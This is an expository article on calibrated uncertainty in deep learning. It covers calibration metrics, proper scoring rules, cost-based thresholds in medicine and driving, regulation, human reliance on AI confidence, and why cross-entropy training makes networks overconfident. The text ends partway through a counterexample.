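# Calibrated uncertainty in high-stakes deep learning, and training losses that fit the data distribution

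## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

In machine learning, a model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a classifier gives 90% confidence to each of a thousand predictions, about 900 of them should be right. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Calibration became a pressing concern in deep learning when *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that a large modern network was far more confident than it was accurate, while a small older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

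People commonly argue that uses such as medicine and driving need confidence estimates that people can rely on, and that standard training often fails to produce them. They conclude that networks need a better training objective, one that makes them represent the distribution their data came from. The rival approach is to keep standard training and correct the network's probabilities afterwards. Judging between the two requires exact definitions, especially of "represent the distribution", which has two meanings.

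### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier takes an input x, say a chest X-ray, and chooses among K labels, say healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis. A neural network computes one raw score for each label. This score is a logit, and it can be any real number. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

A softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The top label stays the same, so confidence changes but accuracy doesn't. Temperature scaling, a popular correction applied after training, rescales the logits in this way. Softmax outputs always sum to one, but whether they match real-world frequencies depends on the training.

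Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. The standard loss is cross-entropy, or log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the label with the highest logit is correct and 2.41 if the label with the lowest is. If the correct label is given a probability of zero, the loss is infinite.

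Log loss on a single case depends only on the probability the model gives the correct label, but the average over a population also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong labels. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 80% of cases have label one, 20% have label two and none have label three. When label one is correct, the outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) have the same loss. Averaged over the population, their losses are 0.64 and 0.50, and no output has a lower average loss than the true proportions, (0.8, 0.2, 0). More generally, expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones for each input, a result Guo and colleagues cite as standard. Networks trained on a finite sample can still give probabilities far from the true ones.

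### Every probability, or only the highest

Write f(X) for the list of probabilities that a model outputs for a randomly drawn input X, and Y for the true label. Full calibration requires, for every label k,

P(Y = k | f(X)) = f(X)_k

A classifier is fully calibrated if, among all the cases where it predicts the same probabilities, say 70%, 20% and 10% for three labels, those labels occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Top-label calibration is a much weaker condition that involves only the highest probability. It requires, for example, that predictions made with 70% confidence be right 70% of the time.

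A model can have perfect top-label calibration and still be dangerous. Suppose a skin-lesion model outputs 0.60 for harmless, 0.40 for infection and 0.00 for cancer on each of a hundred patients, of whom 60 have harmless lesions and 40 have cancer. Its top-label calibration is perfect because its top prediction, harmless, is right 60% of the time, but it rules out cancer in all 40 patients who have it. Guo and colleagues defined "perfect calibration" in the top-label form, and many later papers followed them. Silva Filho and colleagues remark that researchers who adopt this form do not always appreciate how weak it is.

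Both definitions apply to many cases taken together, so only a long run of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is calibrated. One dry day after an 80% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

### Expected calibration error

A network's confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so two cases almost never share exactly the same one, and there are no natural piles to count. The usual way round this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

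ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. For example, suppose a model makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.60. If 51 of the first group and 26 of the second are right, the accuracies are 0.85 and 0.65. With each group in its own bin, the ECE is 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.08.

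A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. In the example, the larger group's point, at (0.95, 0.85), lies below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the smaller group's point, at (0.60, 0.65), lies above it, which means underconfidence. Forecasters were tabulating such comparisons a century ago. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them. A plain reliability diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, so careful authors print a histogram next to it.

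ECE is easy to compute but can hide miscalibration. If all 100 predictions in the example are put into one bin, average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.77, so the ECE drops from 0.08 to 0.04 even though the predictions haven't changed. This happens because one group's underconfidence cancels part of the other's overconfidence. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this problem in general terms, and Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, point out that binned ECE can even be zero for a miscalibrated model.

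Narrow bins bring the opposite trouble. Suppose a bin holds ten predictions whose true chance of being right is 0.9, exactly as stated. Nine of the ten will be right only about 39% of the time. In every other sample the bin shows a gap of at least 0.1, and because ECE takes absolute values, these accidents add up where they ought to cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with samples of 200 and the customary 15 bins of equal width, and ECE systematically reported large errors that did not exist. Bins with equal numbers of cases did better than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample. The choice has consequences, too. For ten trained networks, standard ECE picked the best of three correction methods only three times. An estimator of their own, which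 adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence, picked it seven times. (The best method was itself an estimate, from curves fitted to the data.)

Even a better estimator cannot measure calibration error reliably without assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber state a theorem about the version of the error that squares the gaps. If a model's outputs cover some small interval around a value c, then for any estimator and any sample size, the average estimate can be off by at least c(1 − c)/2 in the worst case, which is 0.125 for c = 0.5. The problem arises with models whose miscalibration varies wildly between neighbouring confidence values. Chatterjee and Barber think such models are rare in practice, and their own measure works well without them. It sorts cases by confidence, multiplies the errors of each pair of neighbours and averages the products. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and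 colleagues (2026) instead fit the best correction they can find and record how much it reduces a loss. On average, both measures are at or below the true error, whereas binning tends to overestimate it. Neither is standard yet, and Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) write in *CalArena* that calibration researchers do not widely regard any estimator as satisfactory.

These problems with ECE are smaller when there is plenty of data. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that label every pixel of an image, recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The values barely changed for most methods, and the ranking of methods stayed the same, probably in part because there were so many pixels. In clinical data, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that overall ECE shifted moderately with the number of bins,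 but at every setting the error for the positive class (condition present) was well above that for the negative class. We can therefore put some trust in a large difference in ECE on the same test set with the same bins, but comparing 0.03 in one paper with 0.04 in another is almost meaningless when the bins and data differ.

### Proper scoring rules, and the model that always gives the base rate

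A scoring rule scores each prediction individually, so it needs no bins. It is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a higher one. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the sum over all labels of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. For a yes-or-no event, many authors use half that sum, which is (p − y)² for stated probability p and outcome y.

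The average of a proper loss mixes two qualities. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, set out the split, which goes back to work on weather forecasts in the 1960s. Let C be the true label frequencies among cases that receive the same output. Then

expected loss = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)]

The term with d is the calibration error, which is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and how often each outcome occurs given those predictions. The term with e is the refinement error, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the output is known. For the Brier score, d is the squared distance and e(C) is the sum of C_k(1 − C_k). For log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and e is the entropy. Converting the model's outputs into better probabilities can remove calibration error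 but cannot lower refinement error, which falls only when the model's scores better separate cases with different outcomes.

The yes-or-no Brier score for the 100 predictions from before can be split in this way, with "this prediction is right" as the event. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007. The refinement error is 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.1675, and the Brier score is their sum, 0.1745. Because refinement error is never negative, the Brier score is an upper bound on its own calibration error, as *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) derives. The bound can be very loose, and in this example it is about 25 times the calibration error.

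If 5 in 100 patients have a disease, a model that outputs 5% for everyone is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, because exactly 5% of the patients who receive that prediction are ill. But the model doesn't help a doctor decide whom to test. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) makes the same point about any forecast that only repeats an event's overall frequency, or base rate.

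For the 100 predictions, the same trick of replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy, 0.77, lowers ECE from 0.08 to zero. But it worsens the Brier score from 0.1745 to 0.1771, because the confidences no longer distinguish safer predictions from riskier ones. Changing the two confidence levels to 0.85 and 0.65 instead also brings ECE to zero, and it improves the Brier score to 0.1675. This is why Silva Filho and colleagues advise using ECE only together with a proper scoring rule.

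### Two readings of "represent the data distribution"

The label distribution, p(y|x), gives the true probability of each label for an input, such as the fraction of patients with X-rays similar to a given X-ray who have pneumonia. The input distribution, p(x), describes how often each input occurs in the data, such as how common X-rays like that one are. Their product is the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x), which describes the data completely.

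On the narrow reading, a network represents the data distribution when it gets p(y|x) right. On the wide reading it must also model p(x), and so the whole of p(x, y). Taking logarithms shows what separates them:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(y|x) − log p(x)

The term −log p(y|x) is ordinary cross-entropy. Used alone, it doesn't measure how well a network models which inputs are likely. A generative classifier does model the distribution of inputs in each class, p(x|y), and computes label probabilities with Bayes' rule: p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

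Even the narrow reading requires more than calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten cases and three possible labels, in which a model gives the same output for six cases. The true label probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for two of the six and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the other four. A perfect correction would give all six their pooled frequencies, roughly (0.17, 0.50, 0.33). The model would then be calibrated, but its probabilities would be wrong for each of the six cases. The Brier score (here the full sum) is 0.71 for the original model and 0.52 after perfect correction, while predicting the true p(y|x) would give 0.45.

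The remaining 0.45 comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance in the outcome. Patients with identical X-rays do not all have the same illness, and no classifier that sees only the X-ray can reduce this part of the score. The other 0.26 of the original score, which Silva Filho and colleagues call epistemic loss, arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Epistemic uncertainty, more broadly, is uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, which more or better data could reduce. A softmax output of 0.5 can come from either kind of uncertainty, since the training data may have included a thousand similar patients, half of them ill, or no similar patients.

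Every guarantee so far also assumes that the data a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. A new scanner changes p(x), and a new disease that casts the same shadow on the lung changes p(y|x). A change in how common an illness is can also be enough to break calibration. If the model that always outputs 5% is used in a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, its calibration error rises from zero to 0.15. If the X-ray classifier is given a photograph of a cat, the softmax still divides a probability of one among healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Only a model of p(x) can represent how improbable the input itself is.

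## Why high-stakes decisions need calibrated probabilities

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they know whether the patient is ill. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, and leaving an ill patient untreated is a miss. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), and not treating has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Treating is therefore the cheaper choice when

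p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For each kind of error, we count only the harm that the right decision would have avoided. If a treatment works for half of the people who need it, failing to treat one of them does, on average, half as much harm as it would if the treatment always worked.

Suppose a missed illness carries a loss of 9 and a false alarm a loss of 1. To minimize expected loss, a doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. Now suppose a model outputs 5% for each of 1,000 patients whose true risk is 20%. A hospital that follows the rule treats none of them and misses the 200 who are ill, for a total loss of 1,800. Treating everyone would have caused 800 false alarms, for a loss of 800. The hospital also has no warning that anything is wrong, because at a risk of 5% it would expect a loss of only 450 from its misses.

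A calibrated model rules out this kind of mistake. Its outputs match how often patients are ill, so applying the threshold to them gives the lowest cost possible from the outputs alone. A calibrated model with better refinement can lower the cost further. If it gave 500 of the patients a risk of 2% and the other 500 a risk of 38%, the hospital would treat only the second group, missing 10 ill patients and treating 310 healthy ones, for a total cost of 400.

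Many calibration errors make no difference to a given decision. A doctor who treats patients when their predicted risk is above 10% will treat a patient whose true risk is 80% whether the model outputs 80% or 95%. But if the model outputs 8% for a patient whose true risk is 12%, the doctor wrongly withholds treatment. In ECE, the first error counts almost four times as much as the second. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe for a particular use, and a model with a high ECE may still be safe.

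The hospital needs calibrated probabilities because the costs of its mistakes differ between patients. If the costs were always the same and higher outputs always went with higher risks, it could use an uncalibrated model with a single cutoff. For example, it could find from its records that about 10% of patients with an output of 3% turn out to be ill, and treat everyone above 3%. But for a frail patient, a needless treatment might cost 4 instead of 1, which raises the risk threshold for treatment to 4/13, or about 31%. The hospital would then need a second cutoff, and another for every other ratio of costs. Working out all of these cutoffs from its records amounts to recalibrating the model.

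Medical imaging also requires different thresholds for different uses. In screening, doctors may accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases, while in confirming a diagnosis they may want the reverse. Microsoft points out that a model that only writes its diagnoses as free text gives users no probability to apply a threshold to. Microsoft's CARE-X model therefore has small classifiers attached to the network that writes the text, which output a score for each finding. The claim that these scores are calibrated comes from Microsoft itself.

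### A risk model that was several times too high

The Pooled Cohort Equations, which two American heart associations published in 2013, show how far a model's probabilities can be from the truth in ordinary medicine. The equations, a conventional statistical model rather than a neural network, estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from heart disease. The guidelines published with them recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for many adults with a risk of 7.5% or more. That threshold is right, by the formula above, if a miss does about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm.

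*Accuracy of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk Equation in a Large Contemporary, Multiethnic Population* (Rana, Tabada and colleagues, 2016) compared the equations' estimates with the records of 307,591 adults without diabetes in a Californian health system. A ten-year risk of 7.5% is roughly a five-year risk of 3.75%. Only 0.90% of people with an estimated five-year risk between 3.75% and 4.99% had one of these events within five years, and 1.85% of those with an estimate of 5% or more did. Some patients may have started statins, which would have prevented some events, but a gap this large is hard to explain by statins alone.

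The equations ranked people sensibly, since the observed rate rose from each risk group to the next, starting at 0.20% in the lowest. A test of ranking alone would therefore not have shown that the predicted risks were too high. But a doctor who relied on those predictions would have prescribed statins to many people whose actual risk was well under the threshold.

### Handing uncertain cases to a person

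A model can pass some cases to a person, which researchers call deferral. The same reasoning about costs shows which cases to pass on. If the model decides alone, its expected cost is the smaller of p × (cost of a miss) and (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Deferring is worthwhile when that expected cost is more than the cost of the person's time plus the expected cost of the person's mistakes.

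If a miss still costs 9 and a false alarm 1, a specialist never errs, and a review costs 0.3, the model should defer to the specialist when 9p and 1 − p are both above 0.3, so when p is between about 0.03 and 0.70. Most of this range is below 0.5 because misses cost so much more than false alarms. A patient with a 5% risk should therefore go to the specialist, even though 5% may look like a confident negative. If an overconfident network outputs 2% for a patient whose true risk is 10%, the patient goes home without a review, at an expected cost of 0.9 instead of the 0.3 for a review.

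Real specialists make mistakes. If their mistakes add an average loss of 0.4 per case, the total loss for a review is 0.7, and the range for deferral shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.30. The average may also be misleading, because cases that are hard for a model can be hard for people too. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"; גואטה, 2026), a report for the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study of how professionals read X-rays. On difficult X-rays, only about 37% of their diagnoses were right, although their confidence stayed very high. A hospital that sends its hardest cases to a person therefore needs to know how well people do on those cases, not just overall.

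RadLE 2.0, a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, measures whether AI models leave a diagnosis to a radiologist when they should. The first version scored only whether the diagnosis was right, on 50 scans that the lab chose for their difficulty. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) used it to compare general-purpose AI models with human experts. Radiologists were right 83% of the time, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model, and three further runs averaged 57%.

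The second version also scores confidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that 16 models each diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model scored 758.

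Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the score that includes confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a separate index of how well models hand over cases, which combines the reliability of a model's own answers, how many cases it answers alone and how well it passes on the rest. Open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and models trained for medicine answered almost every case and were often wrong. According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

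RadLE 2.0 is good evidence that accuracy and usable confidence don't always go together, but it doesn't directly test calibration. The maximum score is 2,000 points over 200 cases, or 10 points per case. A fully confident diagnosis with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of 10p − 10(1 − p), which is above zero whenever p is above 0.5. If the lower confidence levels scale gains and losses in proportion, a model scores best by giving full confidence whenever p is above 0.5 and "I don't know" otherwise, so it needs to determine only whether p exceeds that threshold. The scoring also treats the harm of a wrong diagnosis as equal to the benefit of a right one, and many clinics would want a stricter cutoff. Because the cases are difficult, the scores are weak evidence of performance on routine scans. The Decoder reported that the lab's full paper was still to come.

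### Driving, where errors multiply

Automated driving depends even more on calibration, because the software combines several probabilities before it decides. Suppose a car's sensors detect a shape at the roadside. One network estimates the probability that the shape is a child, a second estimates the probability that a child there will run into the road, and a third estimates the probability that the car will then hit the child unless it brakes now. The product of the three is the probability of a collision if the car doesn't brake now.

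Suppose the true values are 0.5, 0.04 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.01. If a collision is 199 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the risk is above 1/200, or 0.005, so it should brake here. If each network outputs half the true value, the product is only 0.00125, an eighth of the true risk, and the car doesn't brake. None of the individual errors looks large, and the second network's output of 0.02 instead of 0.04 would hardly show up in its ECE.

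Calibration errors also grow when a car combines two sensors that detect the same thing. Suppose an obstacle is as likely to be present as absent, and a camera and a laser scanner each give a probability of 0.9 that it is there. If the sensors err independently, the odds multiply to 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, and the chance that there is no obstacle is about 1.2%. If each 0.9 should have been 0.8, the odds are only 16 to 1, and the chance is 5.9%. The combined chance of error is then almost five times as high as the car calculated, although each sensor's was only twice as high as stated.

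Moving one cutoff doesn't make up for miscalibration well here, though it sometimes can in a hospital. The same product of 0.00125 can come from many combinations of the three outputs, each of which may correspond to a different true risk. Calibrating each output helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the combined probability is calibrated. For instance, fog can mislead the camera and the scanner at the same time, so multiplying their odds counts the same evidence twice. Engineers therefore also have to check the final collision probability against what happens on the road. This takes a lot of data, because events with a probability near 0.005 are rare.

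### What regulators and standards require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires much less than the threshold rule does. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must declare that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. None of these articles sets a limit on calibration error. A provider could declare calibration among its measures, but it could also declare only the percentage of correct answers.

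The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of software that helps doctors assess possibly cancerous lesions to test whether doctors do better with the software than without it, and to show that they do. The regulation's examples of suitable measures include sensitivity (the share of ill patients the test catches), specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and the ROC curve, which plots the two against each other for every possible cutoff. An ROC curve depends only on the order of a model's scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A manufacturer could therefore report an excellent curve for a badly miscalibrated model. These measures are only examples, however, and the list doesn't prevent the FDA from also asking for evidence of calibration.

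ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the main international safety standards for road vehicles, require manufacturers to show that the remaining risk to people is acceptable, but neither sets a maximum calibration error for a neural network. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system mistaking a white lorry for bright sky. A manufacturer would have to show that a network's probabilities are accurate if its safety case relies on them, but might not if it relies on test drives and backup systems instead.

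These rules show that regulators have mostly approached safety through accuracy, testing and human oversight. The law does not currently require networks to be calibrated, though nothing in these rules contradicts the case for calibration.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for a group

A perfectly calibrated model can still consistently underestimate the risk of one group of patients. Suppose a model outputs 8% for 1,000 patients, of whom 800 have a true risk of 4% and 200 have a true risk of 24%. The model is calibrated because 32 + 48 = 80 patients are ill, or 8%. If a missed case counts as a loss of 9 and an unnecessary treatment as a loss of 1, the hospital should treat patients whose risk is above 10%. It therefore treats nobody, for a total loss of 720. If it knew each group's risk, it would treat the 200 high-risk patients and reduce the loss to 440. All the avoidable harm falls on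 those 200 patients, and neither ECE nor a reliability diagram detects it.

One remedy is to require calibration within each group, so that among the patients in any group who receive an output of 8%, about 8% are ill. Multicalibration extends this requirement to large collections of overlapping groups, such as women, people over 70 and women over 70. It is difficult to get enough data for every group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and if 10,000 patients are spread evenly across them, each has fewer than ten patients, too few to tell a true risk of 8% from one of 24%.

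This objection shows that calibration over the whole population is too low a standard, but it doesn't weaken the case for good probabilities. As the groups become smaller, requiring calibration within each one comes closer to requiring the right probability for every input, which is what representing the data distribution means in the narrow sense. Simple corrections after training also become less attractive, since they can't separate groups that receive the same output. The correction would have to use information about the group, or the network would have to learn the difference in training.

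### Whether people use confidence well

Good probabilities are of little use if the people who see them ignore them or follow them blindly. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini study both problems in AI systems that give doctors a second opinion. They use "misuse" for following wrong advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice.

An experiment on skin cancer shows that a machine's advice can sway people strongly even when they also see how uncertain it is. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged 750 cases in total, first alone and then with an AI system's prediction. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, but the AI system alone did better. Participants' accuracy went up on cases the system got right and down on cases it got wrong, so they were not picking out its errors, even though they had done better than the system on some cases before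 they saw its advice.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) draws on an experiment with 272 participants to argue that doctors need something other than confidence scores. According to its abstract, stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but describing the system's record on similar past cases did, and was especially valuable when the system was confident but wrong.

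The experiment is almost certainly the one in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), which had the same number of participants and whose authors all worked on the 2026 article too. The participants were members of the public, not doctors. They judged whether each of 40 people earned more or less than $80,000 a year, and were paid a bonus for correct answers. The AI system was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose its eight errors so that its confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four.

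| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI system | 0.780 |
| The system's prediction only | 0.790 |
| Prediction, and a statement that the system is 80% accurate | 0.796 |
| Prediction, and its confidence in each case | 0.825 |
| Prediction, and its accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. This supports the result on overall accuracy, which matters for the AI Act because a declared accuracy level is the kind of information that made no clear difference here. But the abstract of the 2026 article omits that showing confidence in each case also helped, slightly more than showing accuracy on similar cases. People who saw the confidence scores got 33 of 40 answers right, compared with 32 for the system itself.

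The evidence for the claim about confident errors is weaker. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw either the system's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases followed its low-confidence errors less often but its high-confidence errors more often. On this evidence, showing accuracy on similar cases made confident errors more harmful. The group that saw accuracy followed these errors slightly less often than the group that saw confidence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

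The experiment has limits. Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without an AI system separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so comparisons with that group are less reliable than comparisons among the other four. Participants also learned after each of 50 cases, including ten practice cases, whether their answer was right, so they could work out how far to trust the system. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out. The participants were members of the public, and nobody knows whether specialists would respond to confidence scores the same way.

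Even so, the results on balance support the case for calibration. People changed their behaviour in response to the confidence of each prediction, which helped them when the confidence was a good guide and hurt them when it wasn't. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) similarly concludes from earlier studies that showing confidence scores can help people rely on an AI system appropriately, so long as the scores are well calibrated. But a calibrated model is still wrong in 5% of the cases to which it gives 95% confidence, and people will probably accept most of those errors.

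A doctor can also make a poor decision even with a reliable probability. Suppose a calibrated model estimates a patient's risk at 15%, the treatment threshold is 10%, and the doctor doesn't treat. The doctor may think the true risk is lower, or may accept the 15% but feel it is too small to act on. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes forming the wrong belief about a case from deciding badly given that belief. Better calibration can help with the first problem by making the probabilities more trustworthy. Fixing the second requires changes outside the network, such as displaying the treatment threshold next to the risk.

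## Why standard training leaves networks miscalibrated

Many networks trained with cross-entropy are miscalibrated, even though expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true label probabilities. The main reason is that training lowers the loss on a finite set of examples, and a flexible network can lower that loss without its predictions getting closer to the true probabilities.

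### What the loss rewards

Take one input whose true label probabilities are p_1, …, p_K, and let the network output q_1, …, q_K. The expected cross-entropy for this input splits into two parts:

−Σ p_k log q_k = −Σ p_k log p_k + Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The first part on the right is the entropy of the label, which the network cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the outputs. Since log u is never more than u − 1,

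Σ p_k log(q_k / p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (q_k / p_k − 1) = Σ q_k − Σ p_k ≤ 0

where the sums run over the labels that can occur. The left side is the divergence with its sign reversed, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q_k = p_k for every label. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs p(y|x) for every input that occurs. On the narrow reading of "represent the data distribution", standard training already has the right target.

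If a thousand patients had exactly the same X-ray and 700 of them had pneumonia, a network would get its lowest loss on those patients by outputting a probability of 0.70. But real X-rays all differ, so each one occurs once in the training data, with one label, and the share of its patients with pneumonia is either 0 or 1. A network flexible enough to treat every X-ray separately gets its lowest training loss by giving each recorded label a probability as close to 1 as it can. It then fits the label distribution of the training sample almost perfectly, but not that of the population the sample came from.

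### How logits grow

A softmax never outputs exactly 1, so some loss always remains. With two labels, for example, we can fix one logit at zero and call the other z, which gives the second label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and this is below 1 for any finite z. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every example, so no finite logit size minimizes the loss.

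On new data the same change can do harm, because some predictions are wrong. Suppose a network is right on 90% of a test set and every logit is 2 or −2, so its confidence is always 0.88. The table shows what happens when all the logits grow or shrink together.

| Size of every logit | Confidence | Average loss if all predictions are right (training set) | Average loss if 90% are right (test set) |
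|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 |

Doubling the logits from 2 to 4 leaves accuracy at 90% but raises confidence to 0.98. The loss on each wrong prediction rises from 2.13 to 4.02. This outweighs the small gains on correct predictions, so the average test loss rises from 0.327 to 0.418, even as the training loss falls by 86%. A team that watches only training loss and test accuracy will miss the problem. Temperature scaling can correct this overconfidence after training.

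### The diagnosis of 2017

The best-known measurements come from Guo and colleagues, who trained networks on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small colour photographs in 100 categories. A 110-layer ResNet classified 72% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 16.5%. LeNet-5, a much older five-layer design, classified 55% correctly and had an ECE of 4.9%. On most of the other image and text datasets they tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

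The ResNet still had a better log loss than LeNet, 1.50 against 1.66, because its better separation of the categories more than made up for its overconfidence. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would have been better off with the older network.

Guo and colleagues then varied the design of their networks. ECE rose when they added layers, made the layers wider, added batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They tested each factor on only one type of network and said they could not claim causation.

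More direct evidence for logit growth comes from following a ResNet through training. Late in training, the loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was choosing labels more accurately but giving worse probabilities. The logits also had to be divided by a larger and larger number to get the best held-out loss. Engineers could avoid some of this by stopping training when the test loss is lowest, but here that would have left accuracy two percentage points lower.

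### Overconfidence without too many parameters

The size of modern networks lets them fit every training label, but it only partly explains their miscalibration, as Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) show in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. They studied logistic regression, which is in effect a network with one layer. It multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability.

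Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when the true probabilities have exactly the form it assumes and there are many more examples (n) than weights (d). The model is overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n when that ratio is small. In simulations with 100 weights, it was overconfident with as few as 400 examples and, to a lesser degree, with as many as 10,000.

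The model is overconfident because its learned weights contain errors. Some of its high outputs reflect those errors, and the true probabilities in these cases are less extreme. Suppose the true and learned weight vectors both have length 1 but point in slightly different directions, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. If the features follow the standard normal distribution that Bai and colleagues assume, then when the model's logit is 2, the true logit varies from case to case and averages 1.8. The model outputs 0.88, but the true probability averages about 0.85.

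The proof covers only logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, and Bai and colleagues note that such a penalty would usually reduce the error. Their experiment on real photographs, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 features, also found overconfidence. But they constructed an artificial case in which the trained model is slightly underconfident for outputs between 0.50 and 0.51, so overconfidence is common in these models but not mathematically necessary.

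### When a proper loss does give calibration

Minimizing a proper loss does not always produce a calibrated model, even with plenty of data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single feature x. Half the cases have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two labels are equally likely, and outside that range the label is certain.

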